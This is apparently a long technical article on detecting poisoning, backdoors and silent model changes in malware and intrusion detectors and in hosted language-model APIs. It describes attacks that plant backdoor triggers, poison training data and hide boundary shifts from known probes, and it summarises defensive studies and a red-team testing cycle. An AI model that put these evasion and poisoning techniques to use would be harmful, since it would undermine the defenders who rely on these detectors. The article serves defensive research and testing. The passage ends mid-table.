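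Before the audit, they ask the official model again and count how often it disagrees with its own stored answers. From this they calculate a 99% upper confidence bound on its disagreement rate, p₀. If the reseller disagrees k times in n answers, they raise an alarm when

Pr(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team had 224 questions, and the model disagreed with itself on 3 answers, or 1.3%. The bound is about 4.4%, and it takes 16 disagreements to raise an alarm. Fewer questions or a less consistent model would loosen the bound. In tests of every pairing of 16 models, the method missed 13 substitutions. In all 13, a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, and the team had at most 115 questions.

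Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this rule treats the answers as independent, even though they send questions in batches of ten and one disturbance could affect a whole batch. They point to 44 control tests in which the official model stood in for the reseller and the method raised no false alarms. This result is reassuring but still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 6.6%.

For resellers that might send only some requests to a cheaper model, a paired test allows answers within a batch to depend on each other in any way, provided that the batches are independent. The test treats each batch as one observation and checks whether more answers disagreed in two new rounds than in a stored round from the official model. It calculates the p-value by repeatedly relabelling at random which of the three rounds came from the official model and counting how often the difference is at least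 as large. The same method would suit a detector team whose probes fall into families.

### Frozen and rolling references

Whether a team notices gradual poisoning at all can depend on which reference version it chooses. Suppose an attacker moves the example detector's boundary towards a target by 0.02 radii a week, and the team raises an alarm for any displacement over 0.05.

| Week | Displacement from the previous week's version | Displacement from the original version |
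|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

A team that compares each version with the previous one (a rolling reference) never raises an alarm, even though in week 25 the detector accepts the target at distance 1.5. If the team instead compares every version with the original (a frozen reference), it raises an alarm in week 3.

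Systems that monitor incoming data face the same choice. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing data, distinguishes several types of reference window, the past data against which new data is compared. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of e-commerce data, uses two of these. On one dataset, it slid the window forward so that it always covered the immediate past. On another, it compared every new batch with a fixed set from before the drift, which also required much less computation. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows are better at catching sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while large ones may miss rapid drift.

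A rolling reference is still useful for finding when a sudden shift happened. If this week's version differs from the original by 0.3 and last week's differed by 0.02, the latest retraining caused the shift. A team that has stored every version can also search back through them after an alarm. If the shift happened all at once, bisecting 52 weekly versions takes about six comparisons.

A frozen reference eventually goes out of date. Legitimate changes accumulate until every version exceeds the tolerance, and the alarm no longer provides new information. The boundary may also move so far that the original probes are no longer close to it. The team should then renew the reference, but only after it has investigated the accumulated shift and has separate grounds for trusting the new version. To renew it, the team has to find new crossings on the stored paths and place new probes around them.

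Renewing the reference on a fixed schedule can recreate the weakness of a rolling reference. If the team in the example renewed its reference every two weeks, the displacement from it would never exceed 0.04. Renewing after every alarm is not much safer if the team approves each small shift separately. Eight approved shifts of 0.06 add up to 0.48, almost enough to let the target through. The team should keep the original version and record the total displacement from it, even after adopting a newer reference for everyday use.

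### Testing every week

Each test has some chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up. If a team runs one test a week at the 1% level and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41

A team that tested 20 paths separately each week would expect about ten false alarms a year. It could limit the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% by dividing the 5% significance level by 52, but each test would then need a p-value below 0.001. With 17 changed probes, at least 16 would have to change in the same direction, so the 14 in the earlier example would not raise an alarm.

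A cumulative-sum test combines evidence from successive weeks instead. If x_t is the boundary's movement towards the target in week t, the team calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is the weekly movement that the team tolerates. Movements smaller than k reduce the sum, which never falls below zero, and larger ones increase it. If k is zero, S is simply the distance that the boundary has moved outwards since its innermost position.

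Suppose ordinary retraining moves the boundary by a random amount each week, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 radii. The team sets k to 0.01 and h to 0.1. If the movements are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 weeks. When an attacker adds 0.02 radii a week, the alarm comes after about 10 weeks on average, when the boundary has moved roughly 0.2 radii. A team that checked each week separately would have the same false alarm rate with a weekly limit of about 0.061 radii. It would take 52 weeks on average to notice the attack, but the detector would accept the target after about 25 weeks.

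An attacker can still reach the target before an alarm by moving the boundary more slowly. At 0.005 a week, the boundary reaches the target after about 100 weeks, while the cumulative sum takes about 140 weeks on average to raise an alarm. The team therefore also needs a limit on the total displacement from a frozen reference. The false alarm rate is also accurate only if its assumptions hold. If the boundary regularly moves outwards for several weeks each December, the sum may exceed its limit without any attack.

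E-values are another way to add up evidence. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It resembles the payout of a fair one-pound bet that something has changed. If each new bet is fair whatever the earlier results were, the team can multiply the e-values together, and the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the team continues. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

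e = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.04 gives a factor of 2.5. Six such results in a row give a product of 244, which exceeds the limit of 100 even though none is significant at the 1% level alone. A p-value of 1 halves the product, so unremarkable weeks reduce the evidence for a change.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use e-values to monitor language models that companies offer online. They compare each new set of responses with a baseline. When the accumulated evidence passes their limit, they record a change and adopt the latest responses as the new baseline. This works well for logging when a model changed, but if a detector is being gradually poisoned, automatically adopting a new baseline would mean accepting the changes the attacker has already made.

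### Border inputs

Users of a hosted language model usually want to know whether it has changed at all, but they can see only its output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes with prompts that lie on the border between two answers, the language-model equivalent of boundary probes.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token i a score z_i, called a logit, and then chooses at random with probabilities

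p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the user can often set. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, it picks among them at random. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt that produces such a tie a border input.

A small example shows why ties are useful. Suppose only two tokens matter and an update raises one token's logit by 0.01. The table gives that token's probability before and after.

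| Temperature | Two tokens tied | Token already ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a user would need a huge number of samples to notice either change. At 0.001, a border input goes from an even mixture of answers to a single answer, so a few samples are enough to notice the change. An ordinary prompt doesn't reveal the change at low temperatures because its most likely token stays the same.

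Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general for small changes to a model's parameters. The error rate of the best possible test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio. As the temperature approaches zero, that ratio falls to zero for a prompt with one leading token and grows without limit for a border input. The exception is a change that affects all the tied tokens equally, but almost no direction of parameter change does this.

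The theorem assumes an exact tie, which should almost never happen if logits can be any real number. In practice, the researchers found many apparent ties, which they attribute to rounding and to small variations in how servers run the model. To find border inputs, they send short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep any that produce different answers. They then sample five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples each of the five only three times, for a total of 15 requests.

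Three samples are too few to judge a single prompt, because even if two tokens remain equally likely, all three samples will be the same a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore measure the total variation distance between each prompt's token frequencies and the reference, which runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap, and average it over the five prompts. For five evenly balanced border inputs, the average would be about 0.25 without a change and 0.5 if every prompt had settled on one of its two tokens.

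They tested the method on nine open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. They altered each model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding random noise, in amounts from tiny to drastic. They measured the method's performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one (0.5 for random guessing).

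| Method | Area under the curve | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Best earlier method that sees only output, same budget | 0.61 | $2.20 |
| The same earlier method, larger budget | 0.88 | $67 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Border inputs achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 even after a single step of fine-tuning. A method that also uses token probabilities did slightly better overall, but many services don't reveal them. The results are impressive for 15 short requests, but a user can't tell from an area of 0.9 how often to expect false alarms. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 tests a year, so a false alarm rate of only 1% would produce about 88 false alarms. A user who checks that often needs to combine results over time.

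Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial services this way. They started with 93 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider. They found border inputs on 53 and checked those endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public log confirmed one change, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may relate to the company's announced replacement of a DeepSeek model. The researchers had no independent confirmation for the other five and no way to count the changes they missed, including any that lasted less than four days.

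On average, hourly checks would have cost $0.52 a year per endpoint, and finding the border inputs and sampling the reference would have cost less than a cent. These were cheap models, however. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, all costing at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, the researchers found at least one border input on 78%. The rest would need another method, as would services that hide the model's first tokens.

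### Fixed prompts and sensitive samples

Border inputs are mostly specific to one model. A border input for a model at one provider was more likely than other prompts to be a border input for the same model at another provider, but almost no more likely to be one for a different model. After a real change to the model, the user may therefore have to search for new border inputs.

Leshin and colleagues avoid this by sending the same prompts to every model. Each check takes 800 short requests. They convert the responses into vectors that represent their meaning, and for each prompt compare the new responses Y with the baseline responses X by their energy distance:

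2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here E means an average, and X′ and Y′ are further responses from the same two sets. The formula compares the average distance between the sets with the average distances within them, and the result is zero if the two distributions are the same. To get a p-value, the researchers add up the results for all prompts, then shuffle the responses between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled total is at least as large as the original.

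In controlled tests, the first check after each change detected all four of the following: replacing a model with one from another family, installing a newer version, changing the software that ran it, and storing its parameters less precisely. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly checks to detect. In live monitoring of one model, the developer's own service was completely stable in November 2025, but nearly every check of another provider's service registered a change. An alarm in December coincided with a third provider's move to different hardware, which the provider confirmed it had made after a machine failed. The method had detected a real change in the service, though nobody had retrained the model.

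Alarms set off by changes in instructions or settings are a nuisance to someone who only wants to know whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. Fang and colleagues tested five models under six harmless setups with different instructions, temperatures and background documents. Their own method raised no false alarms in 30 tests. The earlier method from the border-input benchmark raised 29, because it compares whole distributions of responses, which change with the instructions. A user who wants to know about any change would consider many of those alarms correct.

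Users who have their own copy of a model can calculate the most revealing inputs directly. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, start with an ordinary image and adjust it slightly to maximise

‖∂f(W, x) / ∂W‖²

The test uses images on which the model's output depends strongly on its parameters. Before uploading the model to a cloud service, the customer records its outputs on a few of these images, then later checks that the service returns the same outputs. Some parameters have no effect on the output for a particular image, so the researchers choose a set of images that together involve as many parts of the network as possible.

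One test of this method used a traffic-sign classifier that had been poisoned to misread stop signs. With only the classifier's top label visible, two sensitive images revealed the change almost every time, compared with 10.6% of the time for two ordinary images. When a model had been compressed, a single sensitive image detected the change half the time if the service returned one label and every time if it returned the top three. The method raised no false alarms, because the models always gave the same output for the same input. Online language models often give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero, so later methods need repeated samples.

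| Method | Size of one check | Preparation | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | 15 requests | Search for border inputs on the endpoint | Search again |
| Fixed prompts (Leshin and colleagues) | 800 requests | Record a baseline | Keep the prompts, record a new baseline |
| Stable factual answers (Fang and colleagues) | 105 to 681 questions in the main test | Find questions that the official model answers consistently | Find new questions for the new version |
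| Sensitive samples (He and colleagues) | Fewer than 10 inputs | Calculate inputs from the model's parameters | Calculate new inputs |

All of these methods detect change, but none can identify poisoning. The sensitive images exposed the poisoned traffic-sign classifier because its parameters had changed, and they would probably have detected a legitimate update too. He et al. state that their method cannot distinguish the two, and that the customer must calculate new samples after every update. If an operator retrained a detector weekly, the method would probably raise an alarm every week.

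## Ordinary drift, manipulation, and changes that probes miss

When a boundary moves further than expected, the operator has to find out why. The operator should usually keep an update that follows a real change in traffic, but not one that an attacker has shaped. Both can shift the boundary in the same way, so the operator needs evidence beyond the probe results. When no probe result changes, the problem is harder because an attacker may still have changed the detector.

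### What can move a boundary

Concept drift moves a boundary when the detector is retrained on inputs that have really changed. For example, if an office adopts a new video-call program, the retrained detector learns to accept that program's traffic. Engineers can also move the boundary by changing the threshold or the features. A new feature gives every input an extra coordinate, so the same training examples can produce a different boundary.

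Some boundary movement is random. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and processes its training examples in random order, so training twice on identical data produces slightly different boundaries. Labelling errors have a more lasting effect. If antivirus products wrongly label a popular installer as malicious, a classifier trained on their labels will flag similar programs.

Poisoning can resemble any of these. BAE Systems' *THUTMOSE* (2016), a study of intrusion detectors for the US Air Force, uses the term "adversarial drift" for an attack in which someone slowly inserts benign data over many retrainings. Each item is harmless on its own, so an analyst who inspects them one by one may find nothing wrong.

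The team can test most of these explanations by retraining the detector with one thing changed at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Altered threshold | Run the new model with the old threshold |
| New features | Train on the same data with the old features and with the new ones |
| Random variation | Train several times on the same data with different random starting points |
| Labelling errors | Have analysts check a batch of labels, correct them and retrain |
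| Concept drift | Retrain on recent data that outsiders could not influence |
| Poisoning | Retrain without the suspect batch |

Two causes can also interact. A new feature may matter only for new kinds of traffic, so neither the feature nor the traffic would move the boundary alone. To detect this, the team has to train a detector on each of the four combinations of old or new features and old or new data.

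### Working through one case

Suppose the example detector's boundary crossing has moved from 1 to 1.155 on the path to the malicious input at distance 1.5. In the same period, 1,000 new inputs have replaced everything in the detector's memory.

The team first checks the settings. The operator raised the threshold from 1 to 1.05 when releasing the new version. With the old threshold, the crossing lies at 1.105, so the threshold accounts for 0.05 of the displacement and the new mean for the other 0.105. The features are the same as before, and calculating a mean involves no randomness.

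Next, the team works out how much movement to expect without an attack. If legitimate inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 along the path, the means of two separate sets of 1,000 typically differ by about

0.3 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.013

The observed shift is about eight times that. This calculation ignores concept drift, so the team also retrains the detector on each of ten earlier weeks of analyst-checked data, and the largest displacement is 0.03. It then retrains on this week's traffic from an internal network that outsiders cannot reach, and the mean moves by only 0.01. If the two networks normally change together, ordinary drift is an unlikely explanation.

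The direction of the shift is also suspicious. The mean has moved 0.105 towards the target and only 0.01 at right angles to it. With 100 features, a random direction would almost never point so precisely at one target. But legitimate drift isn't random. Traffic from a new backup program can look much like data theft, so legitimate traffic may push the boundary towards an attack. A team that compares the shift with dozens of possible targets is also more likely to find a match by chance.

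The team then checks where the training data came from. One recently opened account sent 100 of the 1,000 inputs. Their average position along the path is 1.05, compared with zero for the other 900. All 100 scored between 0.99 and 1.00 when the detector accepted them. An ordinary customer who can't see the threshold is unlikely to stay just inside it 100 times in a row. If a more careful attacker had spread the inputs across 100 accounts, grouping them by account would not have exposed the pattern, but grouping them by score still would have.

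Lastly, the team retrains without the 100 suspect inputs. The mean returns to zero, and with the old threshold the crossing returns to 1. As a control, the team removes 100 random inputs instead, which typically moves the crossing by only about 0.004, so the suspect batch clearly caused the shift.

This last test would be misleading if the team picked the batch by its position. Removing the 100 inputs that lie furthest towards the target would pull the mean back by about 0.06 even if all the data were clean. The team should define the batch by something else, such as source or date. If the detector is a neural network, the team should also repeat both trainings several times to avoid mistaking random variation for the effect of the batch.

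Retraining shows which data moved the boundary but not why someone sent them. A real customer with unusual software could cause the same shift. In this case, poisoning is much more likely, given the scores just below the threshold and the direction of the shift. The operator can leave the batch out while investigating the account.

### Rejecting data that harms performance

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues automated a similar comparison in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how training on each new email affects a spam filter's performance, and excludes emails that do a lot of harm. They used training sets of only 20 messages and test sets of 50, and repeated the trials five times. One email makes up 5% of such a training set, so its effect is much easier to measure than it would be among 10,000 messages.

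The defence substantially reduced the effect of an attack on SpamBayes that used emails containing long runs of ordinary words. Each such email worsens the filter's verdicts on almost all legitimate mail, so nearly any test set will reveal the harm.

A focused attack is harder to catch this way. For example, an attacker who wants to block a competitor's bid might send spam containing the competitor's name and products. Training on that spam does little harm to the filter's accuracy on a test set that contains no similar bids. The attack can work even if the attacker knows little about the target message. Nelson and colleagues put 300 attack emails into a 5,000-message inbox and found that guessing only 30% of the words in a target email changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

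The example detector has the same weakness. One attack input hardly moves its mean, and even the whole batch of 100 would pass unless the test set included boundary probes on the path to the target. A filter that rejects harmful data can also exclude legitimate examples of a new kind of traffic because they worsen performance on an old test set.

### Two detectors for drifting malware

Another approach is to look for individual inputs that differ from the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies CADE and Transcendent, two drift detectors that work alongside a malware classifier. Analysts can inspect the files these tools rank as most unusual, and operators can add those files to the next training set.

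CADE uses an autoencoder to reduce each file to a short list of numbers. During training, it pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, while still keeping enough detail to reconstruct each file. It then measures a new file's distance d from the centre of each class. If m is the median distance of that class's training files from the centre, the file's anomaly score, as Yang, Lie and Papernot give it, is

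|d − m| / (b·m)

where b is a constant. CADE calculates this for every class and keeps the lowest score, so a file ranks as drifting only if it fits none of the classes.

Transcendent compares a new file with the training files of each class. The file's p-value for a class is the share of that class's training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. In the version studied, a file fits a class better the further it lies on that class's side of a linear decision boundary. Transcendent then calculates

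credibility = p-value for the predicted class

confidence = 1 − highest p-value for any other class

and multiplies the two. A file with a p-value of 0.6 for benign and 0.05 for malicious gets 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If its p-value for benign were only 0.02, it would get 0.019, and Transcendent would rank it as drifting.

The two methods can disagree about the same file. Suppose each file has a single coordinate, with benign files centred on −1, malicious files centred on 1, and the boundary at 0. The median distance from either centre is 0.2, and b is 1.

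| File's position | CADE score | Transcendent's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | Typical, well inside the benign side |
| −0.1 | 3.5 | Drifting, because it is too close to the boundary |
| −5 | 19 | Typical, because it is far inside the benign side |

CADE gives the highest score to the file at −5 because that file resembles nothing in the training data, but Transcendent treats the same file as safely benign. Neither method measures whether someone altered a file on purpose, so a high rank is only a reason to inspect the file.

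### Attacking the classifier and drift detector together

Yang, Lie and Papernot tested whether an attacker could get malware past both the classifier and the drift detector. They used two datasets:

| | Bodmas (Windows programs) | AndroZoo (Android apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,741 malicious, 17,565 benign | 4,542 malicious, 40,947 benign |
| Later files for the drift detector to rank | 2,494 malicious, 3,718 benign | 406 malicious, 3,697 benign |
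| Features the attacker could change | 17 of 2,381 | All 16,978, within a budget |

The attacker knew a random tenth of the training data but lacked full access to the operator's models, so the researchers trained substitute models and looked for one fixed set of changes that would disguise any malicious file. The attacker could only increase feature values, for instance by making a file larger.

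An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the altered malware benign and the drift detector did not select it for inspection. In most experiments, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files, about 8% of the later Windows files and 12% of the Android ones.

Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, attacks designed on a substitute classifier succeeded 77.7% of the time with the smallest changes and 100% with the largest. When the malware also had to get past CADE, increasing already large changes could reduce the success rate. The altered files had such high feature values that CADE's autoencoder placed them far from the benign centre, like the file at −5. CADE therefore marked them as drifting, even though the classifier accepted them.

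Transcendent was more vulnerable to these large changes, because a file can be far from all the training data and still be well within the benign side. It was even more vulnerable when it used the malware classifier's internal representation instead of an autoencoder's. The classifier had not learned to keep the two classes far apart, so moving malware to the benign side was easier.

The researchers also poisoned the models by adding a trigger to benign files without changing their correct labels. A hundred of these files, carrying a trigger from the substitute classifier, were enough for triggered malware to evade the Windows classifier 100% of the time. When the drift detector was included, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to crowding near the benign centre. The autoencoder has to tell the poisoned files apart to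 reconstruct them, and with little room there, it moves files with the trigger further out.

Their measurements support this explanation best for a small autoencoder. On the Windows data, the average distance for files with one trigger rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder and the same trigger, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On the Android data, it rose even with the larger autoencoder.

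An operator should not rely on large attacks to fail. The researchers designed each trigger against either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, and an attacker who accounted for both might avoid that failure. A red team should therefore try several strengths of each attack against the complete system. If it tried only the largest changes, it could conclude that CADE works well and miss a smaller change that gets past it.

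The study also shows how a drift detector can help an attacker poison the training set. The simulated operator retrained on the files that the detector ranked as most unusual, which is a sensible way to follow concept drift but also favors an attacker's unusual files. To simplify this step, the researchers added only poisoned files. A real attacker's files would compete with ordinary drifting ones, so they would probably have less influence.

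### Separating poisoned inputs from drifting ones

In an earlier study, *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish malicious inputs from legitimate new ones directly. They assumed that an attacker had already planted a backdoor. They expected that adding noise to a malicious input would damage its trigger and make the detector flag it again, while the verdict on a legitimate new input would be more stable.

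They tested this on neural networks that classify network traffic. For each input, they made 100 noisy copies by replacing some of its most important bytes with values from malicious training examples. They averaged the network's raw score for "malicious" over the copies and calculated

change = 100 × |average score with noise − score without noise| / |score without noise|

The researchers imitated concept drift by leaving one application's traffic out of the training data. When they left out Gmail and replaced 100 bytes, the score changed by about 225% for poisoned inputs, 150% for Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic.

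The averages are well separated, but individual inputs may not be. The best threshold for detecting poison lay between about 140% and 160%, close to the average for Gmail, so at that noise level it could reject a lot of harmless new traffic. The method also did not reliably recognise drift as a separate category. When the researchers left out traffic from Tinba malware, its scores changed no more than those of familiar traffic. They kept only the eight networks on which the backdoor worked more than 75% of the time, so weaker backdoors might be harder to find.

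Still, accounting for drift made a difference. An older noise-based method, DUBIOUS, caught 96% of poisoned inputs on the same kind of traffic but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly because it rejected benign traffic. Its error rate rose to 72% on the unfamiliar Gmail traffic. On Android malware, Yudin and colleagues again found the largest changes in poisoned apps and the second largest in drifting ones.

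### Backdoors that leave ordinary probes unchanged

All these checks begin with something unusual, such as a shifted crossing or a strange input, but a backdoor may produce neither until the attacker uses it. Suppose the example detector has a third feature that is zero in all normal traffic and in every probe. If an attacker made the detector accept any input whose third feature equals 7, the score and verdict for every existing probe would stay the same, and adding more probes with a third feature of zero would not reveal the backdoor.

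Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, came close to this ideal with a real classifier. They trained it on 600,000 Windows files from EMBER, half of them malicious. To plant the backdoor, they added 6,000 benign files (1% of the training set) that contained a trigger. The trigger was a set of particular values for 8 of the 2,351 features. They chose these with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's verdict.

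The poisoned classifier then recognised less than 3% of malware that carried the trigger, although a clean classifier had recognised all of it before the trigger was added. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, and the false positive rate rose by less than 0.001. Individual verdicts can change in ways that cancel out in overall accuracy, so the verdicts on some boundary probes might still have changed. But ordinary retraining also changes a few verdicts, so a team would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

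That result assumes the attacker can give any feature any value that occurs in benign files. When Severi and colleagues limited the trigger to 17 features they could alter in real Windows programs, the same method reduced detection of triggered malware to 55.8%. A better-disguised trigger, built from combinations of values common in benign software, reduced it only to 83.2%.

The disguised trigger was much harder to remove from the training data. The researchers tried an isolation forest, which flags data points that are easy to separate from the rest, on the 32 most important features. It removed all 6,000 files with the first trigger, along with 11,480 clean benign files, but found only 204 of the 6,000 files with the disguised trigger. An attacker may therefore prefer a weaker backdoor that the defender is less likely to find.

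A backdoor can also be limited to one kind of malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) describes an attack on an Android classifier in which malware authors protect only their own family of programs. Poisoned apps made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. The classifier's F1 score was 0.926 without poison and between 0.923 and 0.928 with it.

| Protected family | Triggered malware from that family accepted | Other triggered malware accepted |
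|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |

These figures count only malware that a clean classifier had flagged. They come from altered feature vectors, but the attack also worked when the researchers inserted the trigger's code into apps, with success rates of 92.5% for Mobisec and 79.1% for Leadbolt. The right-hand column shows that even if testers guessed the Leadbolt trigger exactly, a test on malware from another family would usually show nothing wrong.

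### Shifts between tested paths

A boundary can also change where no probe covers it, without any trigger. Suppose a team measures two paths, 30 degrees apart, from the example detector's mean. They cross the boundary at points about 0.52 radii apart. A more flexible detector could develop a bulge 0.2 radii wide between those points and accept new malicious inputs there while both crossings stayed in place.

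The example detector cannot develop such a bulge, because its accepted region is always a circle or sphere of fixed size. Its owner can find the shift without probes by comparing the old and new means. The owner of a linear detector can compare its weights in the same way. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have far more ways to change locally, and their parameters are much harder to interpret.

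### Poisoning before the first reference

Comparing versions works only if the reference version is sound. Suppose an attacker moved the example detector's mean 0.5 towards the target before the team stored its first reference. Every later version with the same mean would show zero displacement, even though it accepts the target.

The comparison could also make a recovery look like harmful drift. If the attacker stopped and legitimate traffic pulled the mean back to its original position, the crossing would move inwards by 0.5. The team would see a large shift and might respond by restoring the poisoned reference.

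Tests with known correct answers can reveal some of these problems. If the target is a known attack, the reference should flag it, and the team can see a failure to do so without comparing against an earlier version. Such tests don't help with attacks the team has never considered, or with a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know.

A better reference starts with training data that the team has checked and whose source it knows. The team could also train two references on data from separate sources and investigate where they disagree. An attacker would then have to poison both sources in the same way to avoid a disagreement. Some disagreements will be legitimate, since no two offices or malware collections are identical. Yudin and colleagues' method can also help because it examines incoming files without a clean reference, although the team still needs clean examples to choose a threshold.

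### Attackers who know the probes

An attacker who knows the probes can try to move the boundary without changing the detector's verdicts on them. Suppose the example detector has two features and the target lies at (0.9, 1.2), which is 1.5 from the mean. The team measures only the path along the first feature, where the boundary lies at (1, 0).

The shortest attack moves the mean 0.5 straight towards the target, but this path also moves the crossing on the tested path. The attacker can instead move the mean along an arc that stays 1 away from (1, 0). When the mean reaches (0.155, 0.535), the detector accepts the target, and the crossing on the tested path is still at 1. The arc is about 0.56 long, so hiding the attack requires only about 13% more movement.

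A second path that the attacker didn't know about would have revealed the shift. The crossing moves from 1 to about 0.69 in the opposite direction along the first feature, and from 1 to about 1.52 along the second feature. With more features, the attacker could try to satisfy more constraints, but each additional unknown path makes success less certain.

Keeping probes secret is therefore worthwhile, as long as the team can replace them after a leak. Secrecy fails if the probes appear in shared logs, if an insider copies them, or if the attacker can guess which paths a sensible team would choose. It also doesn't help probes that lie in the wrong place, such as the ordinary probes in the backdoor example.

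Rotating probes reduces the damage from a leak. Suppose a team has 1,000 possible paths and chooses 50 at random each week. If a lasting shift affects only 10 of the 1,000, the team has about a 40% chance of testing at least one of them in any week. Over four weeks, the chance rises to about 87%. Rotation is practical because the team has stored the reference version and can measure a new path on both versions at any time. However, an attacker who needs the shift for only one day may finish before the team tests an affected path.

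Random probes are harder to predict, but with many features, the boundary crossings on random paths hardly move. A random search for a backdoor is even less likely to succeed. If a trigger requires particular values of eight features and each feature has ten equally likely values, a random probe has a 1 in 100 million chance of containing the trigger, so a million probes have about a 1% chance of including it.

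Training on random backdoors is more efficient than guessing one particular trigger. A method called MNTD trains thousands of classifiers, half of them with random backdoors, learns which queries best distinguish the two groups, and sends those queries to the classifier under test. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*'s experiments, MNTD detected ordinary backdoors, which protect any malware, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.960. For backdoors that protected only one malware family, the area was between 0.518 and 0.545, barely better than guessing. Giving MNTD the exact features the attacker could use did not help.

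A red team is more likely to find a backdoor if it builds triggers as an attacker would. It can identify features that make files look benign, add them to known malware, and send the altered files to both the reference version of the detector and the new one. If the reference version flags a file and the new one accepts it, the team has found either a backdoor or a new weakness to evasion. Retraining without suspect batches of training data may show which. To find a selective backdoor, which protects only one malware family, the team has to repeat this test for each family. But attackers can divide their own family into smaller groups with separate triggers, or protect only new variants that the team has not yet collected.

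## Running a testing programme

Probes and evasion tests protect an operator only if someone runs them before a new version is released and has the authority to block the release. The team should therefore treat every retrained detector as a candidate and keep the deployed version running until the candidate passes.

### One test cycle

A cycle runs in this order:

1. The system's owner approves the scope in writing, including which systems, accounts and techniques the testers may use and when they must stop.
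2. The team freezes the candidate. It stores the model, threshold, preprocessing code and training data together, with a cryptographic hash of each, so that every later step concerns the same version.
3. Testers run the evasion tests and count the working altered attacks that the candidate accepts.
4. They measure where the boundary crosses each stored path.
5. They compare the results with those of the deployed version and the frozen reference.
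6. If a result exceeds its tolerance, the team looks for the cause by retraining with one thing changed at a time.
7. The person responsible for the detector releases the candidate, holds it, or rolls the system back to an earlier version.

The planning and follow-up resemble the advice in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. MITRE, the US non-profit research organisation behind the catalogue, added an entry on red teams in July 2026. MITRE recommends agreeing on the scope, test times, resource limits and handling of evidence. After a test, the team should remove test accounts, altered data and installed software, give each finding an owner, and retest the corrected system.

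The team should set its tolerances before it sees the results, because a shift slightly over the limit is easy to excuse afterwards. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a retrained network intrusion detector should replace the one in service. It fixed its margins and its rules for judging outcomes before running each confirmatory experiment.

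The same study shows why preprocessing belongs in the frozen package. When candidates had to use the deployed detector's preprocessing, replacing that detector looked more harmful than it was. Under full drift, the average harm disappeared once each candidate had its own preprocessing, and the researchers traced the problem to feature scaling. Suppose an old version divides file sizes by 10 MB, the largest size in its training data. A candidate that inherits this scaling would receive a value of 100 for a new 1 GB file. Testers should therefore store probes as raw inputs, such as files or packet captures, and let each version apply its own preprocessing.

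### An example record

Suppose the example detector has reached version 31. Its mean lies 0.06 from the mean of version 1, the frozen reference, in the direction of the malicious input at distance 1.5. The mean of version 30, the deployed version, lies 0.04 away in the same direction. The test record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
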